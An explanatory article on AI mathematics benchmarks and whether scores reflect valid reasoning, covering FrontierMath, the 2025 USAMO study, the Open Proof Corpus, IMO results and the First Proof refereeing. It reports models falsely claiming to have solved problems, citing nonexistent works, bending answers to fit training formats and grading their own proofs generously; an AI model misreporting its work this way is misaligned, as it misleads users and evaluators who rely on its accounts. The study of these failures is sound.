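# AI reasoning benchmarks and whether models can explain, check and defend their conclusions

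## What reasoning benchmarks measure and what is inferred from them

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Nearly all the systems relevant here are large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and answer by predicting one token after another. Since late 2024, developers have added a further stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model whenever its output passes a check. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write out long step-by-step working (a "chain of thought") before they answer. This working is generated text like the rest of the output, and its steps may or may not be the ones that led to the answer.

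People often read a benchmark score as a measure of something broader than the test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, says that researchers report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with general capabilities, so they treat a good score on a mathematics test as a general ability to reason mathematically. The thesis treats results and capabilities as separate quantities and estimates capabilities from the pattern of results across many benchmarks. Whether a score supports a claim about an ability depends on the ability and on what the graders looked at.

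### Three ways of marking

A final-answer benchmark scores only the end result. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can think at length and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens, and then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A correct answer earns one point and any other earns zero. The instructions tell the model to explain its reasoning first, but the explanation is not scored. This marking is cheap, fast and consistent, but it restricts the test to problems whose answers a computer can compare.

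Proof grading means marking every step of a written argument. Human experts grade proofs for olympiads and journals, and they graded the research proofs in the First Proof project. Expert hours are expensive, so researchers also use models as graders. Whoever or whatever does the judging is called the verifier, and the reliability of the grade depends on it. Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) warn in *FormalProofBench* that a prose solution can omit a critical case or cite a nonexistent lemma, and that expert reviewers can miss such errors.

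Ravi and colleagues instead use formal proof. The model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones or from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have reviewed. They paired 200 graduate-level problems with Lean statements and gave each model up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, try out code and submit. The best model they ran, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the problems in early 2026. Later models have surpassed that figure.

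A Lean check verifies the proof of a formal statement, but not whether that statement captures the original problem, so Ravi and colleagues had a second person review every statement. Formal proofs can also be far longer than prose ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in 18 pages of prose, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the prose could cite a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

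### Six abilities and one score

People take a high score as a sign of at least six abilities:

- answering, which is producing the right result;
- arguing validly, so that each step follows from what came before;
- checking an argument, one's own or somebody else's, and telling a valid one from an invalid one;
- explaining, which means giving an account from which a reader can understand why the conclusion holds and which names what in fact produced it;
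- correcting oneself, which is finding and repairing one's own mistake;
- holding a position for good reasons, which means keeping a right answer when an objection has no force and giving up a wrong one when the objection is sound.

People often have some of these abilities without the others. A referee can find the error in a proof she could never have devised, and many students give up a right answer when a confident classmate disagrees. A final-answer score is direct evidence of the ability to answer but at best indirect evidence of the other five abilities, as an old oddity from school arithmetic shows.

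Striking out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but 12/24 is 1/2. The method is invalid in both cases. The sixes in 16/64 are not a common factor, because the first stands for six units added to ten and the second stands for sixty. The valid method is to divide both numbers by 16. A marker who compares only final answers gives the same point for 16/64 to a pupil who strikes out digits and a pupil who divides, while a marker who reads the working scores them differently.

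Asking more questions exposes the trick only if the examiner picks some on which it gives the wrong answer. If the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), where b is the digit to strike out, the trick gives a/c, which is correct exactly when c(9a + b) = 10ab. Of the 720 ways to choose three nonzero digits that are not all the same, four satisfy this equation, giving 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. An examiner who draws fractions of this form at random will therefore catch the pupil almost at once. But examiners often make new questions by altering an old one, and lengthening 16/64 to 166/664 and then to 1666/6664 produces a set on which striking out the sixes always gives the right answer.

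### The premises between score and ability

Psychologists met this problem first, because nobody can observe something like personality directly. They say a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the term to language models and distinguishes several parts of it. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the phenomenon, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects. A test of simplifying fractions that consisted of forty fractions like 166/664 would have face validity but not content validity. A test's results should also correlate with results on tests of similar abilities, and only with those.

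There is disagreement about what validity consists in. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three influential accounts and, as its title announces, favours the one that defines an ability by its web of relations to other abilities. Another, which the psychologist Samuel Messick put forward in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, locates validity in the evidence and assumptions that link a score to an interpretation of it. Messick and Kane's account is the handier one for reading a headline about a benchmark, since it invites the reader to write the assumptions down. For the inference from "the model scored highly" to "the model can reason" there are at least four:

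1. Unseen questions: the model did not meet the questions, or close copies of them, in training.
2. No shortcut: nothing gets the right answers without the ability.
3. Faithful marking: points go to exercises of the ability and to nothing else.
4. Transfer: the ability extends from these questions to the other tasks people have in mind.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, because older tests could no longer distinguish the leading models. At the time, those models solved under 2% of the problems. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each condensing a few weeks of research into a question whose answer can be checked automatically. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026)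 that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% on 11 July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best scores are now too close to the top for the test to distinguish strong models.

#### Unseen questions

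A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or solutions get into a model's training data. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, which reduces this risk, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what the company could see at that point: all 290 problems in the easier Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest. If OpenAI's models had benefited from the access, they should do better where OpenAI had more access. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on Tiers 1–3, scoring 52% against 42%, but on Tier 4 it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on those it did not. Neither difference is statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though with only 28 and 20 problems in the two Tier 4 groups, the comparison could detect only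 a large leak.

Results on other tests give more reason to suspect that models were trained on the questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that marks final answers. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, but the models did worse, as would be expected if the 2024 questions were in their training data.

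#### No shortcut

The clearest evidence about shortcuts comes from mathematicians who read a model's working. OpenAI gave Epoch AI 29 full chains of thought that o3-mini-high, one of its models from early 2025, had produced on FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* reports fourteen mathematicians' assessments of them. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer. In one of these, the model arrived at a correct conjecture by informal experiment and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing". It occurred in a substantial minority of the correct cases, though more often than not the model solved the problem as its author intended. Relying on a true conjecture is sounder than using an invalid method, but the score is the same with or without a proof.

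The first successes on Tier 4 had a similar flaw. According to QbitAI, models had solved three of the problems by the launch, but their solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. By September 2026 there was some sign of change. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas the solution to his problem was quite close to his own. His reading of the solution is good evidence of real argument on one problem, which the 97.6% figure could not have provided.

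#### Faithful marking

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Two models screened the set for suspect problems, and mathematicians then reviewed it. In Tier 4, they corrected twelve problems and removed seven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar, so the old version had evidently understated the models' performance. Part of the rise from 5% to 97.6% is therefore due to the corrections, but only a small part can be, because the corrections affected 19 of 50 problems and the early models failed nearly all of them.

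If the answer key were perfect, FrontierMath would accurately test whether a model gets the right answers, but inferring that the model has valid arguments for them would still depend on the "no shortcut" premise.

#### Transfer

In September 2026 Epoch AI also published results on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were all unsolved the month before. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the model that saturated Tier 4, solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

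The drop from 97.6% to 3% is easy to overinterpret, because open problems are harder than problems with known answers, writing proofs in Lean adds a large burden, and the budget was tight. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems with larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The low score shows only that a model that had saturated closed questions could not, at a modest price, settle most open ones and write the proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that celebrated solutions to open problems are not a systematic study of what AI can do either, which is why they fixed the problems and the budget in advance.

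Strong performance in one field can also fail to carry over to another. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models struggled with tasks in small invented languages, although one of them had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday sentences, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The paper suggests that some of the older tests never measured what people thought they measured, which it finds more plausible than the new tasks requiring a different ability. It cites earlier work in which scores on school word problems fell when researchers changed the problems in controlled ways. This evidence is only suggestive, because a new task can be harder for reasons unrelated to the validity of an old one.

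### When a low score misleads: "The Illusion of Thinking"

Inferring inability from failure depends on the same kind of premises, and a dispute in 2025 showed how they can be false. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by a group at Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on simple puzzles once the puzzles grew large enough. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) recounts that critics of the technology seized on this as conclusive evidence that such models do not really reason.

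Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles for good reasons, to avoid contamination and to control difficulty exactly. Each of the four puzzles grows with a number N. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces on a line must change places. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with their counterparts without long step-by-step working. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and made 25 attempts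 at each puzzle size.

The plain models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond some size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

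In the comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) made three objections to the paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. He credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple group had scored models as failing on those cases. The group removed the unsolvable cases in a revised version and replied that the models they tested already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in eleven crossings.

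Lawsen's objection about output limits was weaker. At roughly ten tokens a move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the 13-disk solution however well it reasons. The revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. But most of the models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or some 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well below the limit and suggests that they stop early by choice, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This does not fit well with the simulator's records. At eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, whereas stopping early would only leave the list of moves incomplete.

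For the last objection, Lawsen ran an experiment in which he asked models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Several produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the result suggests that the models could state the method even when they failed to carry it out by writing every move. A test that marks only complete lists of moves cannot distinguish failing to carry out the method from not knowing it. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard solutions to these puzzles probably exist in the training data. If so, the program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the models may have recalled it.

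Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the two disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each output short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, where they used only solvable cases, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and had trouble only with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. It also had little difficulty with the two-person boat, the setting in which the Apple group's models had collapsed at three pairs. That collapse therefore seems to reflect the particular models tested more than a general limit on reasoning models.

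The Tower of Hanoi result is harder to dismiss. Small error rates add up over long solutions, so a solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without an error in only about 8% of attempts. But a constant error rate does not fit the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, whereas one error every 40 or 50 moves would have spoiled about half of those attempts. Its errors became more frequent as the puzzle grew. This early-2025 model had a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure exactly and without tools, but many readers drew the much stronger conclusion from the paper that models cannot reason.

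## The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad: final answers compared with full proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six problems for the country's strongest school students and requires a full written proof for each. Students qualify through final-answer contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). By early 2025 the best reasoning models matched top human competitors on the AIME. In March 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT tested six reasoning models on the new USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release. None averaged more than 2 points out of 42.

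### How the judges marked

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six models: OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each of the six problems four times, for a total of 144 solutions. The researchers told the models that they had to include every step, that human judges would mark the work, and that stating the result would not be enough.

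All four judges had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. For each solution, two judges independently gave a mark out of seven without knowing which model had written it. The USAMO does not publish marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own, with partial credit for real progress.

Problem 1 illustrates the kind of proof required. The task is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, the digits of n^k in base 2n are all greater than d for every sufficiently large odd number n. For example, 11³ is 1331, and its digits in base 22 are 2, 16 and 11. To find the digit in position i, counting from zero on the right, take the remainder when n^k is divided by (2n)^(i+1), then divide it by (2n)^i and round down. Both n^k and (2n)^(i+1) are multiples of n^(i+1), so the remainder is too. It cannot be zero,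 because n^k is odd and (2n)^(i+1) is even. The remainder is therefore at least n^(i+1), and the digit is at least n/2^i, rounded down. Since n^k has at most k digits in this base, a large enough n makes them all greater than d.

The judges gave one point for a formula for the digits, three for rearranging it into a form that can be bounded, two for the bound and one for choosing n large enough. Working out examples like 1331 earns no points, even if they are all correct.

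### The scores

The table compares the models' USAMO totals with their results on two final-answer contests from 2025, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The AIME and HMMT results come from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project by largely the same group. *MathArena* did not include o1-pro. The last two columns show the USAMO totals when models did the marking.

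| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | USAMO, human judges (of 42) | USAMO, marked by o3-mini | USAMO, marked by Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 67.5% | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| QwQ | 65.8% | 47.5% | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| Flash Thinking | 53.3% | 35.8% | 1.8 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 49.2% | 31.7% | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| o1-pro | – | – | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 |

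None of the 144 solutions earned full marks. The model with the best AIME score, o3-mini, had scored above 84.4%, which Balunovic and colleagues give as the level of the top 1% of human participants. It came last on the USAMO, though differences of a point or so out of 42 mean little.

A later version of *Proof or Bluff?* covers eleven models, and the best averaged around 30%. Some of the added models, including o3 and o4-mini, came out after the problems were public, so their scores are weaker evidence than those of the original six.

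### What went wrong in the proofs

For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first faulty step and classified it as a leap in logic, an unproven or false assumption, a strategy that could not work, or a calculation mistake. Leaps in logic were the most common. On Problem 2, Flash Thinking checked only the polynomial with roots 1, 2, ..., n, then generalized the result to the whole class of polynomials in the problem. o3-mini often labeled a step "trivial" when the proof depended on it. Most models also tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

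Problem 5 is to find the values of k for which the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients in row n of Pascal's triangle is divisible by n + 1 for every n. The answer is every even k. R1 ruled out k = 4 because it miscalculated the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8. A parity check would have exposed the error, because the numbers in that row come in equal pairs, so the sum of their fourth powers must be even.

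QwQ found the right answer, all even numbers, but then gave 2 as its final answer, justifying this by writing that "the problem requires a boxed answer", although the problem has no such requirement. Developers commonly train models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it and reward the model if it is right. Petrov and colleagues think the same training also leads models to extrapolate from small cases, which often gives the right number but never a proof.

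Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but all six models consistently claimed to have solved the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was added later, also invented sources. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, it cited works that the judges could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title.

The judges also disliked the proofs of Problem 4, a geometry problem. Nine of the 44 attempts by the eleven models were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculation with no geometric idea. The judges' complaint is fair if a proof should explain why the result holds, but the nine proofs are as valid as any others.

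### When models did the marking

Petrov and colleagues also asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 to mark the solutions, giving each of them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked script. The human judges gave the six models an average of 1.4 points, while o3-mini gave them 18.6 and Claude 17.4, both close to half of a perfect score. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, more than twenty times the human judges' score. Both graders gave points for steps that had no justification. R1 had the highest total from the human judges, but o3-mini put QwQ first and Claude put o1-pro first.

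### The Open Proof Corpus: the same problems, marked both ways

The USAMO differs from the AIME in the difficulty of its problems as well as in its marking, so either could explain the fall in scores. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including marked proofs for problems from final-answer contests. For the full collection, thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect, covering 1,010 problems and six models. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those, which implies that each judge errs about 5% of the time. Overall, 43% of the proofs were correct, but this figure is a weak measure of ability because the researchers aimed for problems that models would solve about half the time.

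For 112 problems from final-answer contests of 2025, the researchers kept only solutions that ended in the right answer and had the judges check the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only about 8%, but it lowered o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. A right answer was thus a fairly good sign of a valid proof from Gemini 2.5 Pro but a much poorer one from o3, a difference the final-answer scores did not show.

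In these results, even o3 usually had a valid argument when its answer was right, which also counts against the idea that models of that generation mainly guessed their right answers. Much of the sharp drop in scores on the USAMO must therefore come from the difficulty of the problems, although the six models tested there were mostly older.

#### Prose and formal proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues also compared proofs in ordinary language with formal proofs, using a benchmark of problems from the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83% of the 114 benchmark problems it was tested on. The best formal prover in the comparison, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved under 19% of the full benchmark, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. A private system, Seed-Prover, reached 50% by working in many steps, which the prose models did not do.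 Still, in 2025 a test that accepted only formal proofs would have greatly underestimated what models could prove in prose. General-purpose models have since become much better at writing formal proofs in Lean.

#### Choosing among several attempts

On hard competition problems, o4-mini wrote a correct proof 26% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues had it write eight proofs per problem and then choose one. When it graded each proof separately and submitted one with a good grade, its accuracy rose to 36%. When it compared proofs in pairs in a tournament and submitted the winner, its accuracy reached 47%. These gains required no new training or outside help, so the model could evidently do more than a single attempt showed. It was also better at identifying the stronger of two proofs than at determining whether a single proof was valid.

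#### Models as judges

Model graders did better on the corpus than in the USAMO study. On 292 proofs, a majority vote over five GPT-5 readings agreed with the human verdict 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the difference to newer models, clearer instructions and the easier task of giving a yes or no instead of a mark out of seven.

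A grader's score also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect proofs in the test set. Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 64%, better than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Agreement is also a poor guide to how far to trust a pass when valid proofs are rare. Suppose that 10 proofs in 1,000 are valid and that a grader judges 90% of each kind correctly. It passes 9 valid proofs and 99 invalid ones. On a set like the first USAMO solutions, most of the proofs passed by even a good grader would be invalid.

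Three of the four models that judged both their own and others' proofs were least accurate on their own. o3, for instance, correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and at least 84.8% of those by each of the other three. Models also rarely admitted that they could not solve a problem. They did so in 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

### Ten ways to fail, and one invalid step

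Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, looked more closely at the errors. They gave ten models 200 proof problems, ranging from junior high school to university level, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the results and classify every flaw. Four types dominated in all the models:

- logic violation, a step that breaks a rule of logic or algebra, such as subtracting one inequality from another (1 < 2 and 0 < 5, but 1 − 0 is not less than 2 − 5);
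- hidden assumption, such as using a theorem without checking that its conditions hold;
- vague argument, where words like "obviously" stand in for a reason;
- incomplete proof, such as proving only one direction of an "if and only if".

The other six kinds of error were proving a weaker statement than the one asked for, generalising from a few cases, constructing an object that lacks the required properties, dividing a problem into the wrong cases, assuming the conclusion, and neglecting boundary cases.

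One of o4-mini's failed proofs concerns a circle with centre O and a chord AB that does not pass through O. A point C lies on the circle, on the same side of AB as O. The task is to prove that angle ACB is half of angle AOB. o4-mini drew OA, OB and OC. Since these are all radii, triangles OAC and OBC each have two equal angles. It called these angles x in the first triangle and y in the second, so angle ACO is x and angle BCO is y. Then it wrote that angle ACB equals x + y.

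This is true only when O lies inside the angle ACB. Suppose A, B and C sit at 0°, 60° and 70° around the circle. The angle AOC is then 70°, which makes x 55°, and the angle BOC is 10°, which makes y 85°. The angle ACB is 30°, which is the difference between x and y, not their sum of 140°. o4-mini next claims that the angles AOC, COB and BOA add up to 360°, but here they add up to 140°. A complete proof needs a second case, in which the angle ACB is the difference of x and y and the angle AOB is twice that difference. o4-mini reaches a true result by an invalid method, as in reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes.

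The overall scores in this study deserve less weight than the examples. The best model scored 59.5% and most scored under 35%, but these figures depend heavily on which model judges the answers. o3 scored 32.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and 63.5% when Doubao 1.6 was. Guo and colleagues compared 240 of Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.88). When they differed, Gemini was usually too strict. For example, it rejected a sound proof of the test for divisibility by 11 because the proof used standard facts about remainders that the problem had not listed.

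### From the USAMO to a perfect score at the IMO

The IMO also sets six proof problems worth seven points each. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 problems, a gold-medal score. Both systems solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions by the standards they use for students. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who marked its solutions independently and agreed on the scores. OpenAI's result therefore depends on graders it chose, though it also published the proofs for anyone to check.

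Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick the best in a knockout tournament, and human judges then marked the winning proofs. GPT-5 came first with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.3. One judge looked at some of the proofs the models had discarded and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the selection. The judges did see fewer boxed proofs and fewer signs that models treated every problem as having a numerical answer.

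Results depended heavily on how people used a model. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems inside a harness, which is code that calls a model repeatedly. Their harness had the model draft, criticise and revise a proof.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, became the first AI system to get a perfect score at the IMO, Chen reports. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) adds that a Huawei system also scored 100%. Sixteen months earlier, the best of six leading models had earned 2 points out of 42 on a similar contest.

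### Could the models not reason, or had training rewarded only their answers?

Many people took the low USAMO scores to mean that language models cannot reason. Petrov and colleagues called the models of the day inadequate for rigorous mathematics, but they also pointed to a cause that developers could change, which was training that rewards final answers whether or not the argument is valid. The two explanations overlap, because a model that has never been rewarded for valid proofs may be unable to write them. But if the reward was the problem, scores should rise once developers reward good arguments as well, whereas more training of the same general kind should not help much if language models cannot reason in principle.

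The later results rule out the claim that language models cannot, in principle, write valid proofs, at least for olympiad problems. Systems built on language models went from scoring almost nothing to gold-medal level in four months, and to full marks a year after that. They did this on new problems, under a marking system that gives little credit for a right answer alone. The Open Proof Corpus had already made the claim doubtful, since most of the right answers in it came with valid proofs.

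Some direct evidence supports the explanation from rewards. QwQ's boxed 2 is hard to explain any other way. DeepMind said it had trained its 2025 system further with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, among other things. In a small experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately changed the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge proofs, rewarding it when it agreed with the human verdict, and its accuracy on single readings rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. Judging proofs is a different skill from writing them, and the test proofs came from the same source as the training proofs, but the result shows that a better-aimed reward can quickly improve a skill that final-answer training had left weak.

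It is unclear how much of the rise came from the reward, because between March 2025 and July 2026 developers also built larger models, gave them more time to think and had them choose among many attempts. Without any change to the model, selection alone took o4-mini from 26% to 47%, and a harness made a far larger difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. To isolate the effect of the reward, someone would have to train two copies of a strong model with the same computing power, one on final answers and one on proofs, and compare their proofs. None of these studies did so.

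The olympiad results also do not establish that models can now detect their own failures. Their inability to do so was what most troubled the USAMO judges. A perfect score provides no evidence either way, because the system solved every problem. Unpublished research problems are a better test because models fail on them more often.

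## First Proof: research proofs refereed by mathematicians

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. No model can have seen the proofs in training. Experts in each field referee the attempts much as they would for a journal. Even the best systems fail on some problems, so the referees' reports also show how systems present proofs that do not work.

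The organisers are Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas and Lauren Williams of Harvard. They ran three batches of ten problems in February, June and October 2026.

### Why the rules tightened

In a 2026 lecture quoted by Epoch AI, the mathematician Terence Tao listed weaknesses in the evidence that AI can do research mathematics. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. Outsiders cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the system, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Using unpublished problems largely addresses the concern about existing literature, but the February batch did little about the other weaknesses.

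In that batch the organisers posted ten problems online and gave anyone a week to try them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, but nobody formally graded them. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, and sometimes could not tell how much of the work was the system's own. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* adds that companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, using methods that outsiders could not inspect.

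For June, the organisers decided to run every system themselves, admit only publicly available systems, and pay experts to grade the proofs.

### How the June test worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Mathematicians contributed problems with proofs of at most eight pages, up from five in February. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. They wrote down in advance what was new in their proof and how hard the problem had been. A human expert checked each proof.

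The organisers then had the contributors try the candidate problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two problems, one because it reduced immediately to a known result and the other because a model found a reference that made it easy. The models solved none of the ten problems included in the test.

Between 28 May and 1 June the organisers ran four systems on their own cloud account. Each system received all ten problems, had 24 hours and got no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness were both built mainly on the same OpenAI model, while Princeton's Momus was built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors at OpenAI's end left ProofCouncil without a solution to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions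 to grade.

Thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three referees read each solution. They chose among four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. A referee unsure whether an error was minor had to ask whether a competent mathematician could be trusted to fix it without review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution.

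Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil passed six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness passed five each, and Momus passed one, though software faults had corrupted some of its runs.

### One problem and its four referee verdicts

Problem 3, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, needs little background. Some items have a total weight of 1, and each is kept with probability p, independently of the others. On average, the kept items weigh p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept items weigh at least p with probability at least p, however the weight is divided among the items.

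Most values above 1/3 fail. If p is between 1/2 and 1 and there are two items of weight 1/2, the total reaches p only when both are kept, which happens with probability p², less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, three equal items give a counterexample. At p = 0.4, for example, at least two of the three must be kept, which happens with probability 0.352, less than 0.4.

The inequality does hold when p is 1/k for a whole number k. Suppose we paint each item at random in one of k colours. The weights of the colours add up to 1, so at least one colour weighs 1/k or more. All the colours are equally likely to weigh that much, so each does with probability at least 1/k. Keeping only the red items, say, is the same as keeping each item with probability 1/k.

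The hard part is the rest of the range from 0 to 1/3, where Milojević and Sudakov suspect that the inequality always holds. They proved it for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect the problem with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. The conjecture is, in effect, that if you draw k of n numbers at random, and n is at least 4k, there is at least a k/n chance that their average is at least as high as the average of all n. This is nearly the same problem, except that the number of items kept is fixed. They got their bound from a partial result on the conjecture.

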